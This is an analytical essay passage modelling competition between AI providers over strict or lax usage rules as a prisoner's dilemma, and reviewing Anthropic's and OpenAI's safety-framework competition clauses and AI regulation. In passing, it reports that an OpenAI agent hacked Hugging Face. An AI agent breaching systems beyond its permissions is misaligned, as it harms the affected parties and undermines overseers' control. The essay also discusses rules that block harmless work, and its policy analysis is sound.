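Suppose two equally good providers share a market, and each chooses strict or lax rules. If both choose the same rules, they divide the customers evenly and each earns 100, before any costs from misuse. If only one goes lax, it takes business worth m from its strict rival, because its customers meet fewer blocks. It also loses business worth t to that rival, because some customers trust a strict provider more. A lax provider also pays an average of c for incidents, such as lawsuits and cancelled contracts after someone misuses its model. Each provider then earns:

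| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Stay strict | 100 | 100 − m + t |
| Go lax | 100 + m − t − c | 100 − c |

Whatever the rival does, going lax pays more than staying strict when m − t > c.

Suppose m is 10, t is 3 and c is 5. A provider that goes lax alone earns 102, and its strict rival earns 93. The rival can earn 95 by going lax too, so both end up with 95, although they would have earned 100 if both had stayed strict. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If t is 6 instead, a provider that goes lax alone earns only 99. A provider with a lax rival earns 96 by staying strict and 95 by going lax too, so both providers stay strict.

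The cost c includes only what the provider itself pays, so a profitable choice can still do a lot of harm. Suppose one provider's lax rules cost fraud victims and hacked companies 20. In the first example, that provider gains 2 by loosening its rules alone, and its rival loses 7, so society benefits only if customers gain more than 25 from getting their harmless work done. Customers could easily gain that much from loosening a rule that mostly blocks routine debugging, but this is much less likely for a rule that blocks help with biological weapons.

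### What the simple game leaves out

In this game, the strict provider loses every sale that its lax rival gains from fewer blocks, but in a partial exit it loses almost nothing. Suppose the blocked tasks are worth 8 to whoever accepts them, and ignore trust. A provider that goes lax alone earns 100 + 8 − 5 = 103, while its strict rival still earns 100. If the rival followed, the two would share the blocked work and each earn 100 + 4 − 5 = 99. The rival therefore stays strict, leaving one permissive supplier to serve a niche. This is better for the strict provider than a race to the bottom, but the blocked use continues at the other company.

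Safeguards also cost money to run. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That monitoring seems to cover the company's own development work rather than its customers' requests, but classifiers that screen customers' requests also use computing power. If going lax saves a provider k, it pays when m − t + k > c. With t at 6, a saving of 2 would be enough to lead both providers to return to lax rules. Research that makes safeguards cheaper can therefore help keep them in place.

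Providers also make this choice repeatedly, which favours strictness if they can see what their rivals are doing. In the first example, a provider that goes lax gains 2 a month until its rival follows, after which each earns 5 a month less than before. If the rival follows within a month, going lax is a bad choice for any company that plans to stay in business. If the rival takes a year to notice, the lax provider gains 24, and both providers have to be lax for about five months before its losses cancel that gain. Anyone can read a new usage policy on the day it appears, but outsiders can't see how sensitive a classifier is, so a provider could quietly loosen its classifiers.

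*Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) models a similar choice for social media platforms. Each user posts one kind of content and enjoys content within a certain range. Users join a platform if what they like there outweighs what they dislike, and the platform chooses which range of posts to allow.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 users enjoy only polite posts, and a rude post annoys them twice as much as a polite one pleases them. The other 40 post rudely and enjoy everything. Without moderation, each polite user gets 59 units of pleasure from the other polite users and 80 units of annoyance from the rude ones, so the polite users leave and 40 people remain. If the platform bans the rude users instead, 60 remain, so the strict rule gives it a larger community.

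When the researchers added competition, the outcome depended on what the users were like. Some large platforms could choose almost any rules without losing members to a newcomer, while others could lose members whatever rules they chose. The outcome for AI providers probably depends on their customers too, since a bank and a drug developer want different things from the rules.

But API customers never see one another's requests. A bank's service does not get worse because a scammer uses the same AI, so the main reason moderation attracts users in this model does not apply. This suggests that t is usually smaller for an AI provider than for a social network. API customers may still worry about their supplier's reputation, or want protection from members of the public who misuse the customers' own chatbots.

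### Competition clauses in safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI both take competition into account in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle their models' most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did, but it dropped that commitment in a rewrite of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

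The policy now includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
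| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

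A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The table leaves out the hardest case, in which a close competitor has such a model and weak safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate.

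The condition about holding a lead fits the game well, because a provider far ahead of its rivals can expect a small m when customers who leave must accept a worse model. It therefore loses less by being strict and can promise more. The commitment to match careful competitors addresses the prisoner's dilemma. If each of two providers binds itself to be strict whenever the other is, they are choosing between 100 each and 95 each. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

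These conditions don't apply to the restrictions that customers complain about most. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include classifiers and looser access for trusted users, are in the first group. A biologist who threatens to take her work to a laxer competitor therefore can't cite the clause about a significant lead as a reason for Anthropic to stop blocking her requests.

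GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, gives another reason for the February change. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old commitments had never been irrevocable. Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop some of them if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

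OpenAI's framework contains a clause for when a rival goes lax first. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attaches four conditions. It would:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
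- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's.

The third condition is easiest to meet when misusers blocked by OpenAI could do just as well with the rival's model. If that model is weaker, loosening OpenAI's safeguards would give them a better one. But OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, at a time when it would be losing business to the rival.

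The last condition limits how far a race to loosen rules could go, because a provider can relax its rules in response to a rival but must stay more protective than that rival. If every provider honestly followed the clause, none would loosen its rules first and the clause would never apply. But one developer outside the arrangement would be enough to trigger it.

OpenAI may change this wording. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in late September that the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices.

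Both companies expect competition to put pressure on safety. But Anthropic says it fears losing its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to do safety research, rather than losing customers who resent refusals. These losses are connected, because customers' payments help fund the next model. Both frameworks deal with severe harm, however, so either company could change its rules on erotic fiction or medical advice without invoking a competition clause.

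### Do strict providers pull others up?

Anthropic answers the prisoner's dilemma by arguing that a strict provider can change its rivals' choices. A provider that runs a safeguard successfully shows that it is affordable. Customers may then start to expect the safeguard from every supplier, which raises t, and lawmakers may require it. In the first example, t needs to rise only from 3 to just above 5 for both providers to prefer strict rules.

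Anthropic's best example is the safety frameworks. When it announced the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that California, New York and the EU had drawn on such frameworks for their rules. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and the order of events can't prove that one company copied another, but the companies' frameworks are similar.

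OpenAI may have moved towards Anthropic's approach again in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, around five core values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted that the change echoed the written constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. The article also mentioned the growing scrutiny of OpenAI after its agent hacked Hugging Face, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason for the change. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new document.

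Other examples are closer to customers' work. OpenAI's rule on professional advice resembled one that Anthropic had announced shortly before. When OpenAI replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon, it published limits much like the two over which Anthropic had lost the contract.

Other safeguards, such as Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, did not spread. OpenAI instead built a way to detect misuse without holding the data, and Anthropic then announced a system that leaves the data with the customer. Anthropic may have helped to spread the aim of its rule, but it had to give up the data retention that customers disliked.

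Anthropic has also been slow to follow a rival. When OpenAI paused some training work in August over safety concerns, Anthropic said it saw no current need to do the same, Axios reported. It later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks but said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This is consistent with Anthropic's policy, which commits it to try to match a rival's better safeguard but not necessarily to delay.

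In these few cases, competitors copied frameworks, principles and written limits more readily than a rule that barred paying customers from using a product. A strict provider that wants others to adopt an unpopular rule probably has to make it less burdensome first, or get a government to impose it on everyone.

### Common rules as a remedy

A law can solve the dilemma by adding a penalty to c. In the first example, a provider gains 2 by going lax, so an expected penalty above 2 keeps both strict. If regulators catch only one breach in ten, the fine must exceed 20, which is a fifth of what the provider earns.

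A common rule can benefit the providers it covers even if it doesn't cover every supplier. Suppose the rule causes two regulated providers to each lose business worth 3 to a foreign competitor, which they would win back by loosening their restrictions. Each earns 97 under the rule and would earn 95 without it, so they benefit as long as the loss is less than 5. The public may benefit less, because some misuse moves to the unregulated supplier along with the business.

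Three laws already apply to AI developers or soon will. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

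| | Restrictions on customers | Open-weight models | Foreign providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties | Indirectly, through duties to reduce severe risks | Covered, with lighter duties for less powerful open-source models | Covered if they offer a model in the EU |
| State laws | Indirectly, through the developer's own published framework | Covered if the developer is large enough | Hard to enforce against companies with no business in the state |
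| White House accord | No common usage policy | No reported limit on release | None signed |

None of these rules specifies which requests providers must refuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European requirements, covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Those categories overlap with the cyber and biology classifiers. OpenAI counts influence operations and election interference as harmful manipulation. But a provider can choose how to reduce these risks, so two companies could both obey the law while one blocked far more harmless biology requests than the other. A customer could still gain a lot by switching to the less strict company.

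Open-weight models are the largest gap in common rules. The EU can require the developer of a powerful open-weight model to assess and reduce its risks before release, but the developer cannot recall copies afterwards. Common rules for hosted models therefore prevent the most harm when open-weight models are far less capable than hosted ones.

The penalties also differ. Under the AI Act, the EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the 100 in the game stands for turnover, a 3% fine would just be enough, provided regulators caught every breach. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A single fine would cost such a company less than 0.2% of its revenue. The Californian law probably works more by letting customers and the press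 see broken promises than by fining developers. The White House accord has no penalties because it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026).

Laws can reach customers more directly by regulating how AI is used instead of the model. A rule that a clinician must review AI advice applies to a clinic whichever model it chooses, including one it runs on its own machines, so the clinic can't avoid the rule by switching. This works for businesses that regulators can inspect, but much less well for criminals working in secret.

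Providers have been asking for more shared rules. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety of all relevant frontier developers, and that countries should harmonise their requirements. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September for common measurements and incident reporting. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared standards that would limit how far AI can surpass people.

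According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting the more careful ones behind. It complained that it had paused training, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This is the visibility problem from the repeated game, and OpenAI's proposal does not fully solve it. The company wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its published scores come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

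Common rules also carry the risk of being too strict. In the game, two strict providers each earn 5 more than two lax ones, so they have a reason to agree on strict rules even if those rules block a lot of harmless work. Customers could not then take that work to another provider. This risk is lower if a public body writes the rules after hearing from customers than if the providers agree on them among themselves.

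### When customers cannot leave

If m is small, a provider can keep a rule against biological weapons that its rivals have not adopted, but it can just as easily keep a rule that shuts out competitors or reflects its executives' tastes. The pressure from departing customers depends on how much a rule inconveniences them, not on how much harm it prevents. Where customers can't leave, the usage policy works like private regulation, except that the people it governs have no vote and often no appeal.

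*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) responds to this worry by proposing rules for AI providers modelled on net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should treat internet traffic equally. A provider could not "unreasonably or unjustly discriminate" in price, speed or quality between customers in similar situations. The rule would also cover the provider's own products, so it could not reserve better service for them.

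The main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant used Claude by default. When reports appeared that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access. Anthropic executives said openly that they did not want to help OpenAI. Anthropic also sold a competing assistant, Claude Code, which gave it a further reason to act. It later stopped xAI from using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool and an Anthropic customer, and neither case involved misuse.

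Ramzanali and Rajan cite Menlo Ventures' estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of business spending on model APIs in 2025. The same estimates show OpenAI's share falling from half at the end of 2023 to 27%, which suggests that customers do move. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can still do lasting damage. They have a point about start-ups, since a company that loses the best coding model for three months may lose its own customers before another model catches up. The danger is much smaller for a bank with three approved suppliers.

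A neutrality requirement would affect some restrictions far more than others. A biology classifier that treats every customer alike would probably pass, even if it blocked too much. Fable 5's limits on developing frontier AI would be harder to defend, because Anthropic uses its own models for that work. Anthropic could argue that safety concerns justify the difference, and a regulator would have to decide whether to believe it. Verified access would be an even harder case, because the regulator would have to decide whether a small company and a large institute doing the same research are in similar situations.

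The proposal is therefore a better remedy for favouritism than for excessive strictness. It could also make justified restrictions legally riskier. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that providers may refuse terrorists and criminals and slow down known spammers, but providers often have to act on suspicion before they know who the customer is. If each decision could lead to a legal complaint, a cautious provider might wait for more proof, and some customers who misuse the service would keep their access in the meantime.
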